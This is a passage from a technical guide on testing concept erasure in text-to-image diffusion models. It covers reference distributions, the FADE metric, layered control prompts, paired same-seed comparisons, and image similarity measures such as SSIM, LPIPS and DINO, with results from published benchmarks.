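The products add up to $Z = 0.406$, and dividing each by $Z$ gives the new shares. The ratio of dogs to rabbits stays at three to one. A model that drew cats 1.5% of the time and dogs the rest of the time would have a KL divergence of 1.12 from the original, compared with 0.83 here. The formula also solves the "vehicle" problem, because it changes the share of each kind of picture and doesn't need to put the prompt in either set.

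The formula works less well when the prompt names the target. If the original model answers "a cat" with a cat 98% of the time, the same $\beta$ leaves cats in a third of the images. The limit $\delta$ permits this because it applies only to the average over prompts. Doubling $\beta$ reduces cats to about 0.5% of the images, but the formula replaces them with whatever the original model drew by mistake in the other 2% of cases. If the original model always draws a cat, the formula provides no replacement.

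The energy still has to define the boundary of the target. TILDE, which George and colleagues built on this formula, calculates the energy from an image's CLIP similarity to short descriptions of the target. The energy is 0 up to a similarity threshold and rises steeply above it. When they removed the threshold while erasing Pikachu, accuracy on related concepts fell from 76% to 8%. If the target is "cat", a picture of a kitten would probably score above the threshold, so TILDE would tend to remove kittens whether or not the user wanted that.

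### Comparing an edited model with a retrained one

To check an edited model against a retrained one, George and colleagues use FADE (Functional Alignment for Distributional Equivalence), the metric that Cho and colleagues introduced. It adds the KL divergences in both directions:

$$\text{FADE} = \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{retrained}}\,\|\,p_{\text{edited}}) + \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{edited}}\,\|\,p_{\text{retrained}})$$

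Both models generate images for the same prompts, and the metric compares how probable each image is under each model. Diffusion models don't give these probabilities directly, so Cho and colleagues add known noise to an image, have both models predict the noise, and compare their errors over 100 noise levels. A smaller error means the image is more probable under that model. This is an approximation, and sampling noise can make a term negative, so they take absolute values before adding the terms.

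FADE has no natural scale, so its scores need baselines. Two retrained models that differ only in their training seed score between 0.27 and 1.92, depending on the style. The original model, compared with a retrained one, scores between 84 and 108. The four interventions that Cho and colleagues tested score between 149 and 342, so all four moved the model further from the retrained one.

However, a model can have a low FADE score without having erased the target. For Van Gogh, the original model scores 108 and still produces his style every time, while ESD scores 209 and never does. A model can also score low on the target's prompts and be damaged elsewhere. In George and colleagues' tests on styles, an intervention called SHS scores 150 but gets only 30% of unrelated prompts right, while a version of ESD scores 200 and gets 82% right. TILDE has the lowest score, 130, which is still above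 the 84 to 108 that Cho and colleagues measured for an unedited model, although each team trained its own references.

### A specification to write before testing

Someone who wants to erase cats could settle all of this in half a page before generating any images:

- Target: domestic cats of any age or breed, in photographs and drawings.
- Erase set: prompts that name a cat, including "kitten" and "tabby", and prompts that don't name one but often produce one in the original model.
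- Preserve set: all other prompts, including "lynx", "tiger" and "dog". "Pet" belongs here too, but the pictures must not contain cats.
- Mixed prompts: everything else the prompt names must appear, and must not take on the cat's colour or other attributes.
- Replacement: another animal or an empty space, with the rest of the scene intact.
- Borderline cases: cat-shaped mugs and people in cat costumes, which count towards neither score and get a separate line in the results.
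- Reference: the original model with the same prompts and seeds for the preserve set, and the replacement rule above for the erase set. There is no retrained model, so the results will not support a claim that the edited model behaves as if it had never seen a cat.

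## Choose the control prompts

A specification can put "all other prompts" in the preserve set, but a tester can run only a sample of them. The choice of sample strongly affects how selective an intervention looks.

A good sample has five layers, because each kind of control misses some kinds of damage. For the target "cat", they could look like this:

| Layer | Example prompts | Catches | Misses |
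|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated concepts | "a bicycle", "a house" | General collapse | Damage close to the target |
| Near controls | "a lynx", "a tiger" | Suppression that spreads to similar things | Loss of things that accompany cats but look different |
| Co-occurring concepts | "a scratching post", "a ball of wool" | Loss of things that often share a picture with the target | Loss of lookalikes |
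| Compositional prompts | "a blue chair and a brown dog" | Missing objects, swapped colours, wrong counts | Loss of any concept the prompts don't name |
| General captions | "two people waiting at a bus stop" | A broad decline in quality | Severe loss of a few concepts |

Each layer needs its own score, since a pooled average would mostly reflect whichever layer had the most prompts.

### Unrelated concepts and near controls

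Amara and colleagues concentrate on near controls in EraseBench, which pairs them with targets through four relations:

- Visual similarity: "cat" with "tiger", "cheetah", "lynx" and "panther".
- Artist similarity: Van Gogh with Paul Cézanne and Émile Bernard.
- Subset-superset: mostly members of the same class, such as "goldfish" and "guppy".
- Paired terms: things that people often mention together, such as "sun" and "moon" or "lock" and "key".

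Each concept has over 10 prompts, ranging from "a lynx" to a full jungle scene, and each prompt has 10 seeds. CLIP then chooses the concept name that best fits each image. These are the percentages of images in which it recognises the requested concept:

| Model | Target object | Similar objects | Similar artists | Paired terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.5 | 85.0 | 69.0 | 88.5 |
| UCE | 41.8 | 82.7 | 61.0 | 86.1 |
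| ESD | 24.5 | 65.9 | 40.3 | 70.6 |
| MACE | 15.6 | 66.4 | 49.2 | 70.7 |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7 | 64.3 | 27.4 | 64.6 |
| Receler | 8.1 | 65.4 | 22.8 | 57.5 |

Four of the five interventions lose about 20 points on similar objects. UCE loses only 2.3 points, perhaps partly because it leaves the target recognisable in 41.8% of images.

The results for single concepts show why unrelated controls are not enough. After Receler erases "cat", recognition falls from 94% to 12% for "lynx" and from 100% to 27% for "tiger". It stays at 100% for "house" and "hot air balloon", so a test with only those two controls would have found no damage.

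Each target needs more than one near control. When UCE erases "goat", "sheep" falls from 99% to 37%, but "bighorn sheep" falls only from 99% to 96%. A tester who chose only one of these animals would not see how much the damage varies between similar concepts.

Recognition is also a poor measure of image quality. After UCE erases "cat", an automatic score based on human ratings, which is higher when images have fewer visible distortions, drops from 87.7 to 72.4. Amara and colleagues also asked 11 people to compare 50 pairs of images of non-target concepts, with one image in each pair from the original model and the other from a model changed with UCE. The participants generally preferred the quality of the original model's images and found fewer distortions in them.

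### Why UCE keeps 67% in one benchmark and 93% in another

*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* tests six interventions on SEE's 5,056 prompts, with four images per prompt. On the preserve set, CLIP detects the requested concept in 92.2% of the original model's images. That falls to 66.9% after UCE and to between 53.3% and 57.6% after MACE, ESD, AdvUnlearn, SPM and RECE (another closed-form edit).

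SEE measures a control's closeness to the target by the similarity of their CLIP text embeddings and by the number of attributes added, removed or replaced to turn one prompt into the other. By both measures, closer controls degrade more. For example, erasing "cup" cuts "wine glass" from 91% to between 41% and 47% for the four interventions with published results.

EMMA uses the same 79 objects and the same version of Stable Diffusion, yet Wei and colleagues find that UCE keeps 93.4% of random objects and 86.0% of similar ones. The original model scores about equally well on both benchmarks, so SEE's prompts are not simply harder to draw. The gap probably comes from differences in design:

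- **Prompts.** EMMA asks for "an image of a bicycle". Nearly all of SEE's prompts add attributes, as in "small red wooden bicycle". An intervention may leave bicycles intact but disrupt the combination.
- **Boundary.** In this part of EMMA, the target is always a whole object, and the controls are 15 random objects and 5 similar ones. When SEE erases "blue couch", the controls include "red couch", which is closer to the target than anything on EMMA's lists. The damage can also spread through a shared adjective. In the published examples, erasing "blue couch" stops the models from drawing a blue chair, and erasing "green broccoli" stops them from drawing a green handbag.
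- **Scoring.** EMMA's classifier ignores attributes, so a red chair counts as a chair. SEE checks for the whole concept, so a red chair should fail if the prompt asked for a blue one.

The other interventions that appear in both benchmarks show the same pattern. MACE keeps 91.6% of EMMA's random objects and 55.5% of SEE's preserve set, and ESD keeps 87.8% and 53.9%. The gap is therefore unlikely to come only from how each team set up UCE. But neither team ran the other's prompts, so the explanation is an inference from the two designs. Scoring SEE's 79 plain prompts separately would be a simple test of part of it.

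### Concepts that appear with the target

Some concepts look nothing like the target but often appear in the same pictures. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Co-occurring Associated Retained Concepts in Diffusion Unlearning*, test one such concept for each of three targets: "person" after removing nudity, "stars" after removing Van Gogh's style, and "freshwater" after removing the tench, a fish. They prompt the changed model for the concept and check whether CLIP ranks the concept above 80 unrelated object names for each image. The CARE score is the share of images that pass.

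The "person" check passes for 97% of the original model's images, but for only 36% after AdvUnlearn and 11% after STEREO. A model that can no longer draw people is much less useful, and a list of lookalikes could easily miss this loss. For example, EraseBench's near control for "nudity" is the Venus de Milo.

These scores depend heavily on the network that judges the images. When Kim and colleagues replaced CLIP with a similar network called SigLIP, AdvUnlearn's score rose from 36% to 80%, well above the original model's 47%. They describe the ranking of interventions as consistent, but these results contradict that. Stronger support comes from human counts of the concepts in the images, which correlate closely with the CLIP-based scores (r = 0.905). The main exception is STEREO's "person" images, where people could make out degraded figures that CLIP did not recognise.

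To find co-occurring concepts, Kim and colleagues start with images of the target. They list the words that CLIP rates closest to each image and keep those that recur most often. This list needs sorting because it can include synonyms for the target and irrelevant words. For nudity, it included "naked", which belongs in the erase set, and "scarlett", which is irrelevant. They automatically group the words and discard the groups closest to the target and farthest from it, but someone with only a few targets could sort the list by hand.

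### Compositional prompts

After an intervention, a model may still draw each object correctly on its own but fail when a prompt combines them. Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues tested for this in *Erasure or Erosion?* (2026) after removing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 16 interventions. They used two existing benchmarks, GenEval and T2I-CompBench++, which test colours, counts, positions and combinations of objects, and left out any prompt that named the target.

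On GenEval, AdvUnlearn draws a single object correctly in 93.1% of cases, compared with 92.5% for the original model. With two objects, it succeeds in 19.9% of cases, compared with 35.1% for the original. In the example images, it often leaves out the first object in the prompt. UCE, which does little damage in many other tests, falls to 26.8% on two objects.

Removal doesn't seem to require this damage. The ACE intervention removed nudity for 99.5% of the test prompts and still scored 34.3% on two objects.

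Komaei Koma and colleagues also use pairs of prompts that differ only in the target. They took 200 prompts that produce nudity and had a language model rewrite each one without it, so "a naked man" became "a man". They then scored automatically how well each picture matched the rewritten prompt. The score was 0.273 for the original model, 0.268 after UCE and 0.097 after AdvUnlearn. Such pairs make good controls because they keep the rest of the scene the same, and they often also test co-occurring concepts.

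SEE uses mixed prompts, such as "an image of a wooden bench and a bird", to measure attribute leakage, for example when the bench disappears and the bird becomes wooden. The original model makes this kind of mistake in 35.0% of images, according to CLIP. The rate rises to 52.1% after UCE and 61.1% after SPM, with the other four interventions in between. In the bench example, the model's attention maps suggest that this happens because the influence of the word "wooden" shifts from the bench to the bird.

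Recent work makes compositional tests more demanding. *Mosaic* (2026) introduces a benchmark that requires a model to remove several targets from one picture and keep the rest of the scene. Earlier tests of multiple targets used a separate image for each. *Compositional Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Hierarchically Grounded Semantic Surgery* (2026) treats keeping attributes attached to the right objects as a separate requirement from removing the target.

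### Damage to styles and objects

Every picture has both a style and a subject, so removing one may damage the other. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024) built a dataset, *UnlearnCanvas*, to separate the two kinds of damage. It shows each of 20 kinds of object in each of 60 artistic styles, and labels every picture with both. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the dataset and trained classifiers to recognise the styles and objects.

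If the target is a style, in-domain accuracy is how often the model gets other styles right, and cross-domain accuracy is how often it gets objects right. For an object target, the roles are reversed. These are the averages for four of the nine interventions, in percent:

| Intervention | Style erased: other styles | Style erased: objects | Object erased: other objects | Object erased: styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
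| ESD | 81.0 | 94.0 | 55.8 | 44.2 |
| UCE | 60.2 | 47.7 | 39.4 | 34.7 |
| EDiff | 73.9 | 98.9 | 94.0 | 48.5 |
| SalUn | 90.4 | 95.1 | 96.4 | 99.6 |

When EDiff erases an object, it keeps 94.0% of the other objects but only 48.5% of the styles, so a test of objects alone would miss most of the damage.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that cross-domain accuracy is harder to keep than in-domain accuracy. It is lower in 14 of the 18 comparisons across the nine interventions, but higher for SalUn on both styles and objects, and for ESD and EDiff on styles.

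The finding doesn't necessarily conflict with the greater damage that EraseBench and SEE find close to the target, because a concept in the same domain may not be a near control. Here, "dog" shares a domain with "sea" and "trees", and the in-domain average includes them.

UCE has the lowest accuracy of all nine interventions on both measures when the target is an object, but it preserves the most in SEE and on similar objects in EraseBench. The fine-tuned base model and the list of concepts UCE was set to preserve may contribute to this difference. Whatever the cause, a ranking from one set of controls may not hold for another.

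The grid also allows narrower targets. For example, a model that has to stop drawing dogs in Van Gogh's style should still draw cats in his style and dogs in Picasso's. Zhang and colleagues tested targets of this kind. ESD kept 84.4% of unrelated prompts, but only 4.9% of prompts with the same style and a different object and 14.7% of prompts with the same object and a different style. It had in effect removed much of the style and the object along with the combination.

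### General captions

General captions are the easiest control prompts to obtain, because COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, includes thousands of them. They reveal a broad decline in quality and cover many things a tester would not think to list. COCO also has many pictures of common targets such as cats, so the tester first needs to remove captions that mention the target.

FID, the usual score for this layer, can look good even when a model has severe local damage. When MACE removes Van Gogh's style, FID improves from 14.1 to 12.6, but Kim and colleagues' score for "stars" falls from 89% to 5%. In Komaei Koma and colleagues' tests, AdvUnlearn has trouble with two objects, yet its FID is 18.5, close to the original model's 17.9.

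### Where near controls come from

Someone who knows the target well can name a few near controls, but testers with many targets need a systematic method. Four methods are common, and each misses different controls.

*Language models* can quickly suggest concepts that resemble the target in many ways. Amara and colleagues gave a language model a target and an example, then asked for four similar concepts to keep and three paraphrases to erase. A person still has to check whether each answer counts as part of the target. EraseBench's published lists use "sundae" as a control for "ice cream" and "panda" as a control for "bear", although a sundae contains ice cream and a giant panda is a bear. They also use "violin" as a control for "emerald", which is probably a copying error.

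*Taxonomies* distinguish subtypes from siblings, so they help keep kittens out of the controls for "cat" if kittens are part of the target. They are less useful for finding resemblances that cross categories. Moon and colleagues found that erasing Pikachu also damaged the model's output for "banana", which a taxonomy would hardly place near Pikachu.

Comparing the target with thousands of words by *embedding distance* can reveal such unexpected neighbours. The distances come from a text encoder, which may place two names close together because they share a word rather than because the things they name look alike.

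*Activation distance*, which Wang and colleagues used, is the most direct way to find concepts that the image model processes similarly to the target. But it favours subtypes and requires running the model on every candidate.

A sensible procedure is to collect candidates from at least two of these sources, remove any that fall within the target, and finalize the list before looking at the changed model's images. Someone who picks controls because their images visibly got worse will overestimate the average damage.

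*Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents* (2026) argues for going beyond fixed prompt lists and uses language-model agents to look for weaknesses. An agent that adapts its prompts may find damage that no list anticipated. But because the agent searches for failures, its failure rate doesn't estimate how often ordinary prompts will fail. The new cases it finds are more useful as candidates for the next control set.

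### Keep training concepts out of the test

Many interventions use a retain set, a list of concepts that the procedure is meant to protect. If the same concepts appear among the controls, the test shows whether the model kept what it was trained to keep, but gives very little evidence about everything else.

UCE's formula directly protects a list of concepts, so high scores on that list are expected. AdvUnlearn's default retain set uses COCO prompts, which may partly explain why its FID on COCO captions barely changes. Kim and colleagues' own intervention, ReCARE, trains on a list of words that co-occur with the target. It scores 94% on "person" after removing nudity. This result is much stronger if "person" and its synonyms were not on the training list.

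Amara and colleagues show that the choice of retain set can affect both preservation and suppression. When they erased "cat" with a retain set of unrelated concepts such as "house", "elephant" and "boat", images of similar animals were still distorted. Adding "tiger" and "panther" to the set improved those images but did not restore their original quality, and it also made cats gradually reappear. This evidence comes from example images, so it doesn't show how large the effects are on average.

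Testers can check whether protection extends beyond the retain set by dividing the near controls into two groups before training and reporting results for both. If the target is "cat", the retain set could include "tiger" and "panther", while "lynx" and "cheetah" appear only in the test. Different names for the same animal, such as "puma" and "cougar", have to stay in the same group. If testers also use controls to choose the intervention's strength, the final test needs a third group that wasn't used to make that choice.

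Interventions are also harder to compare because some accept a retain set and others don't. Amara and colleagues kept each intervention's default, which reflects how people are likely to use it, but a difference in scores may then come from the retain sets instead of the methods. Giving the same retain set to every intervention that accepts one would remove part of this problem.

### Drop controls that the original model cannot draw

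A control concept can only show a loss if the original model draws it reliably. Amara and colleagues had people check the candidates and remove those that models consistently struggled with, but CLIP still recognises "ibex" in only 46% of the original model's images. After Receler erases "goat", the ibex score is 45%, so the concept appears to be preserved. "Sheep" falls from 99% to 28% after the same erasure.

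Low starting rates can also distort percentage changes, because a few images can produce a large change. On GenEval's position prompts, such as one object to the left of another, the original model succeeds only 3.3% of the time. SPM scores 3.5%, which the paper reports as a 7.7% improvement, and MACE scores 1.0%, a 69.2% loss.

Before testing an intervention, the tester can run every candidate prompt through the original model and keep those with a success rate above a set threshold, such as 80%. The tester should then measure the baseline on new seeds, because some candidates will have passed by luck.

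That threshold would be too strict for some compositional prompts, since Stable Diffusion 1.4 draws two objects correctly only about a third of the time. The tester could use easier combinations, or accept a lower rate and generate more images. The tester should also publish the list of dropped controls, because it is likely to include rare concepts that the original model drew unreliably, and the results don't measure the intervention's effect on them.

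## Compare images made from the same prompt and seed

Most of the scores so far count how often a classifier recognises the concept in the prompt. If the original model generates a photo of a spaniel for "a dog" and the modified model generates a cartoon poodle, both images count as correct. Comparing the two models' images from the same prompt and starting noise shows this change.

### The paired design step by step

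1. Choose the prompts for the erase set $E$ and the preserve set $P$, and several seeds for each prompt.
2. Generate the starting noise for each seed once, save it, and load the same copy into both models. A seed can produce different numbers on different hardware.
3. Keep the sampler, the number of steps, the guidance strength, the image size, the numerical precision and the batch size the same.
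4. Generate one picture per prompt and seed with each model.
5. Score the difference within each pair.
6. Average over the seeds of each prompt and then over the prompts, separately for $E$ and $P$.

The sampler is the rule that turns the current grid $z_t$ into the next one:

$$z_{t-1} = \mu(z_t, c) + \omega_t\,\xi_t$$

Here $\mu$ depends on the noise that the network predicts for prompt $c$, $\xi_t$ is fresh random noise, and $\omega_t$ sets how much of it the sampler adds. DDIM, a common sampler, normally sets $\omega_t$ to 0, so the only randomness is in the starting noise. Other samplers add noise at every step, so both models also need the same $\xi_t$. If the intervention's own code draws random numbers, the two runs can get different noise even with the same seed.

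Precision matters because many people run these models with 16-bit numbers, which have only about three significant digits. A graphics processor may add the same numbers in a different order on another run and round the results differently. Each step starts from the previous step's result, so a tiny difference can grow.

If $d(x,y)$ is a distance that equals 0 for identical pictures, the two results are

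$$D_E = \operatorname*{mean}_{p\in E,\;s} d\big(M_0(p,s), M_1(p,s)\big), \qquad D_P = \operatorname*{mean}_{p\in P,\;s} d\big(M_0(p,s), M_1(p,s)\big)$$

A selective intervention should give a large $D_E$ and a small $D_P$. But a large $D_E$ doesn't show that the target is gone, so a detector is still needed. If the cat moves from the sofa to the floor, for example, the image changes a lot but still contains the cat.

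### What each measure responds to

The simplest distance is the mean squared error over all $N$ pixel values, which run from 0 to 1:

$$\text{MSE}(x,y) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i - y_i)^2$$

Many papers convert the mean squared error (MSE) to PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio), which is $-10\log_{10}\text{MSE}$, so an MSE of 0.01 becomes 20 decibels. A higher PSNR is better. Others use the L1 distance, the mean absolute difference. All of these respond to any change in colour or position, however trivial.

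SSIM (structural similarity) compares small windows at the same place in both pictures:

$$\text{SSIM}(x,y) = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + C_2)}{(\mu_x^2 + \mu_y^2 + C_1)(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + C_2)}$$

In each window, $\mu$ is the mean brightness, $\sigma^2$ is the variance and $\sigma_{xy}$ is the covariance. The small constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ keep the fraction stable when the other terms are near zero. The score for a pair of pictures is the average over all windows, and identical pictures score 1. SSIM is sensitive to local pattern and contrast, but a slight change in overall brightness has little effect on it.

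MSE and SSIM both penalize small shifts in position. If black and white stripes one pixel wide are shifted sideways by one pixel, every pixel flips, so the MSE is 1, the worst possible value, and SSIM is close to −1. If a plain grey image replaces the stripes, the MSE is only 0.25 and SSIM is close to 0. By both measures, the grey image is therefore closer to the original than the shifted stripes are, even though most people would struggle to tell the shifted stripes from the original.

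LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) is a distance, despite its name. It runs both pictures through a network trained to recognise objects, such as AlexNet, and compares the activations:

$$\text{LPIPS}(x,y) = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l}\sum_{h,w}\big\|\,w_l \odot (\hat a^{\,l}_{hw}(x) - \hat a^{\,l}_{hw}(y))\big\|^2$$

Here $\hat a^{\,l}_{hw}$ is the activation of layer $l$ at position $(h,w)$, scaled to length one. Layer $l$ has $H_l \times W_l$ positions, and the weights $w_l$ come from fitting the measure to human judgements. LPIPS responds to edges, textures and parts of objects. It is less sensitive to small shifts than SSIM because its deeper layers cover larger areas of the image, but it still compares the images position by position. Scores from versions built on different networks are not interchangeable.

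CLIP image similarity and DINO similarity turn each whole picture into a single vector $f(x)$ and take the cosine of the angle between the two:

$$\text{sim}(x,y) = \frac{\langle f(x), f(y)\rangle}{\|f(x)\|\,\|f(y)\|}$$

CLIP was trained on captioned images, so it responds mostly to what a caption would mention, such as subject and style, and less to exact positions or counts. DINO was trained on images without captions and retains more visual structure, so it is better at telling one spaniel from another.

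DreamSim also starts from vectors of this kind. It joins the outputs of several such networks into one vector $g(x)$, adjusted to match people's choices about which of two pictures is more like a third, and reports

$$d(x,y) = 1 - \cos\big(g(x), g(y)\big)$$

It sits between LPIPS and CLIP, since it responds to layout and pose as well as to content.

It makes sense to use one measure sensitive to position and one sensitive to content. *Instruction-based Image Editing* (Zang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how people who build training data for image editing filter pairs of original and edited pictures by L1 distance and CLIP image similarity to check that the unedited areas stayed the same.

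### Agreement with human judgement

None of these measures matches human judgement closely. In *CLPIPS* (Trinh, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2026), 20 people tried to reproduce target pictures by rewording a prompt, and ranked their ten attempts at each target by similarity to it. The same group had previously found only moderate agreement between standard measures and rankings of this kind. Refitting only the weights that combine LPIPS's layers significantly improved its agreement with the rankings. LPIPS's features therefore capture more of what people notice than its default weights reflect. *CLPIPS* also reports that DreamSim outperforms LPIPS in some tests that depend on a picture's meaning.

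The task differs from judging an intervention because ten attempts with ten different prompts probably vary more than an original picture and its pair. The rankings also test only the order of the scores, so they aren't evidence that an LPIPS of 0.2 is twice as bad as 0.1.

A tester can repeat the check on a small scale by asking people to rank $n$ control pairs from least to most changed, and comparing their order with the measure's. Spearman's rank correlation does this:

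$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i \delta_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $\delta_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of pair $i$. With ten pairs, swapping two neighbours lowers $\rho$ from 1 to 0.99, and swapping the first and the last lowers it to 0.02.

In *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation*, Kim, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 50 people an original picture and the results of four interventions that removed nudity from it. Participants chose the picture that best removed the nudity and kept the rest. PAIR, the paper's own intervention, received 49.2% of the votes, but agreement between voters was only moderate (Fleiss' kappa was 0.46, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is full agreement). A language model that judged the same 50 cases chose PAIR 74.0% of the time. On a scale of 0 to 100, the average SSIM scores were 75.1 for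 PAIR, 74.6 for ESD, 72.0 for RECE and 71.3 for AGE, a method that redirects the target to a related concept. PAIR ranked first on both measures, but its half-point lead in SSIM gives little indication of how clearly people preferred it. Some of that preference was for better removal, which SSIM does not measure.

### ESD's table of ten styles

An early example of the paired design comes from the 2023 paper on ESD. Gandikota and colleagues erased ten styles one at a time, then used the AlexNet version of LPIPS to compare the original and changed models' pictures, both for the erased style and for others:

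| Erased style | Erased style, LPIPS | Other styles, LPIPS | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ajin: Demi-Human | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| Andy Warhol | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Rembrandt | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Thomas Kinkade | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Kelly McKernan | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Vincent van Gogh | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Tyler Edlin | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Kilian Eng | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
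| Pablo Picasso | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Caravaggio | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Mean | 0.375 | 0.211 | 0.164 |

The erased style changed more than the others in all ten cases, but by very different margins. For *Ajin: Demi-Human*, a Japanese comic series, the target changed three times as much as the other styles, perhaps because a comic has little in common with the paintings among the controls. For Van Gogh and Caravaggio, the target changed only one and a half times as much. Erasing Rembrandt caused the largest change in both the target and the other styles, so it would rank first if only the target were measured and last if only the other styles were.

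The table has no error bars, and its third column doesn't separate close neighbours from distant styles. The table shows that the pictures changed, but not that the target style is gone.

Some LPIPS scores for style erasure come from a different comparison. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues, 2026) defines its score as the distance between generated images and real works by the artist. These scores can't go in the same table as ESD's, even though both are called LPIPS.

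### What an LPIPS of 0.2 means

The other styles in ESD's table moved by about 0.2 on average. Whether that is a lot depends on two yardsticks, which a tester can measure with the original model alone. The first is the distance between a picture and a rerun with identical settings, $D_{\text{rerun}}$, which captures numerical noise. The second is the distance between two pictures of the same prompt from different seeds, $D_{\text{seed}}$, which shows how a wholly different picture would score. The control score then has a place between them:

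$$u = \frac{D_P - D_{\text{rerun}}}{D_{\text{seed}} - D_{\text{rerun}}}$$

A value of 0 means the intervention changed the control images no more than a rerun would, and a value of 1 means it changed them as much as a different seed would.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that LPIPS is 0.01 between reruns and 0.60 between two seeds for "a bicycle". A control LPIPS of 0.20 then gives $u = 0.19/0.59$, or 0.32. For "a red circle on a white background", LPIPS between two seeds might be only 0.25, because the prompt allows so little variation. The same control LPIPS of 0.20 then gives $u = 0.79$, so the intervention has changed the image almost as much as a new seed would.

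ESD's table includes neither yardstick, so its 0.21 can't be placed on this scale. Yardstick values from one test are hard to apply to another, because both vary with the prompts, the image size and the network inside LPIPS. Measuring them takes little extra work, since ten seeds per prompt already provide 45 different-seed pairs and the rerun needs only one more batch. A sham intervention can supply a third yardstick, which shows how much the procedure changes images without its target-specific part.

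Two published results give a rough idea of what 0.2 looks like. The first comes from the paper on UCE, in which Gandikota and colleagues erased growing numbers of artists and compared pictures for ordinary photo captions:

| Artists erased | 1 | 5 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.47 |

With 50 artists removed, the pictures differed from the originals by 0.22, but an automatic score for how well they matched their captions had barely changed. The score dipped slightly at 100 artists and had fallen by almost half at 1,000. On these captions, a distance of 0.2 therefore meant a different picture that still fitted the prompt, and 0.47 meant a broken model. Distances can be higher than 0.47, though, because two sharp pictures with different layouts could be further apart than a sharp one and a ruined one.

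For artists whom the researchers had neither erased nor protected, interference was negligible up to 50 erasures and grew beyond 100. The LPIPS scores on captions rise without such a threshold, by 0.08 between one and ten erased artists, 0.17 between ten and 100, and 0.17 between 100 and 1,000. Whether interference is "negligible" therefore depends on how much change is acceptable, and someone who wants identical pictures would already object at ten. When the researchers erased ten artists, they needed to protect at least 500 others to leave the remaining artists almost unaffected.

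In a user study of ESD, the second result, Gandikota and colleagues showed 13 people five real works by an artist and asked how confident they were, from 1 to 5, that a sixth picture was by the same artist. The original model's imitations averaged 3.21. The average fell to 1.12 after ESD erased that artist, which is evidence of suppression that the LPIPS table doesn't provide. When ESD had erased a different artist, the average was 2.92.

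For the five styles in that study, LPIPS on other styles averages 0.20. A change of that size went with a loss of about 0.3 points in how convincing the other artists' styles were. The two 95% intervals overlap slightly, so the true loss could be smaller. The comparison is loose because the table and the study may have used different prompts. The question was about authorship, so a picture could have become clumsier without losing points. Even real works by the artist scored only 3.85, which left fairly little room for scores to fall.

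### When low similarity is harmless

The main objection to paired similarity is that it counts every difference as damage. The first denoising steps set the layout that later steps build on, so a slight change to the network's early predictions can move a bicycle from the left of the picture to the right. The new picture may be just as good, but LPIPS and SSIM would still measure a large difference.

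A change in the bicycle's position counts against the claim that a component affects only Van Gogh's style, because the intervention changed something that the model uses for bicycles. The change doesn't harm a company's customers, because few of them will ever reuse an old seed.

If LPIPS shows a large change but DINO or CLIP similarity stays near its rerun value, the image probably has the same content in a new arrangement. If that similarity also falls, the content has probably changed. This doesn't prove harm, since an image with a different breed of dog can be as good as the original.

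The direct test is to show people both pictures in random order, without saying which model made which, and ask which is better and which follows the prompt more closely. If people prefer the original model's picture about half the time, the change is harmless to users, however large the LPIPS distance. If they prefer it 80% of the time, the intervention has lowered quality. Amara and colleagues' user study of UCE took a similar approach.

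### When high similarity hides a failure

A picture can also lose something important and still score well. Suppose a portrait loses its glasses, which cover 2% of the area. If the local LPIPS is 0.80 there and 0.01 elsewhere, the average is about 0.03. An intervention that shifts every colour slightly but keeps the glasses might get a worse score of 0.05. Comparing whole-picture vectors can miss the loss too, because a portrait without glasses is still mostly the same portrait.

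The remedy is to check named details separately. If the prompt asks for glasses, a detector or a person can look for them in both images of each pair. Examining the least similar pairs as well as the average also helps, as does reporting how many control pairs differ as much as images made from different seeds. If 95 pairs have a distance of 0.05 and five have a distance of 0.60, the mean is only about 0.08, and the five bad pairs may all come from the same concept.

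On prompts that contain the target, high similarity may just mean that the intervention did nothing. Research on image editing has the same problem, since an editing program should change one part of a picture and keep the rest. Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2025), in *h-Edit*, tested several such methods on 700 pictures, each with a mask that marks the area to edit. They found that two of them, PnP Inversion and NMG, often just reproduced the original when the edit was difficult:

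| Method | LPIPS outside the edited area | Match to the whole new description | Match of the local change to the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative-prompt inversion | 0.069 | 0.246 | 0.140 |
| NMG | 0.056 | 0.249 | 0.087 |
| PnP Inversion | 0.055 | 0.250 | 0.095 |
| h-Edit | 0.049 | 0.253 | 0.147 |

PnP Inversion and NMG beat negative-prompt inversion on preservation. They also beat it on how well the picture matches the new description, because most of that description already fit the original picture. Only the last column, which compares the change in the picture with the change in the text, shows that they often failed to make the edit. h-Edit has the best score in all three columns, so a method can make the edit and still preserve the rest.

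The experiments with PAIR show the same effect in concept erasure. SPM has the highest SSIM on prompts that produce nudity, 80.7 against 75.1 for PAIR, but 25.0% of its pictures still contain nudity, compared with 2.7% of PAIR's. Kim and colleagues therefore call SPM's similarity score uninformative, and compare similarity only among interventions that leave nudity in fewer than 10% of pictures. They also trained PAIR on deliberately faulty data. When every training pair was faulty, the intervention did less, so SSIM rose from 75.1 to 78.1 and nudity rose from 2.7% to 11.3%.

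### Prompts that contain the target

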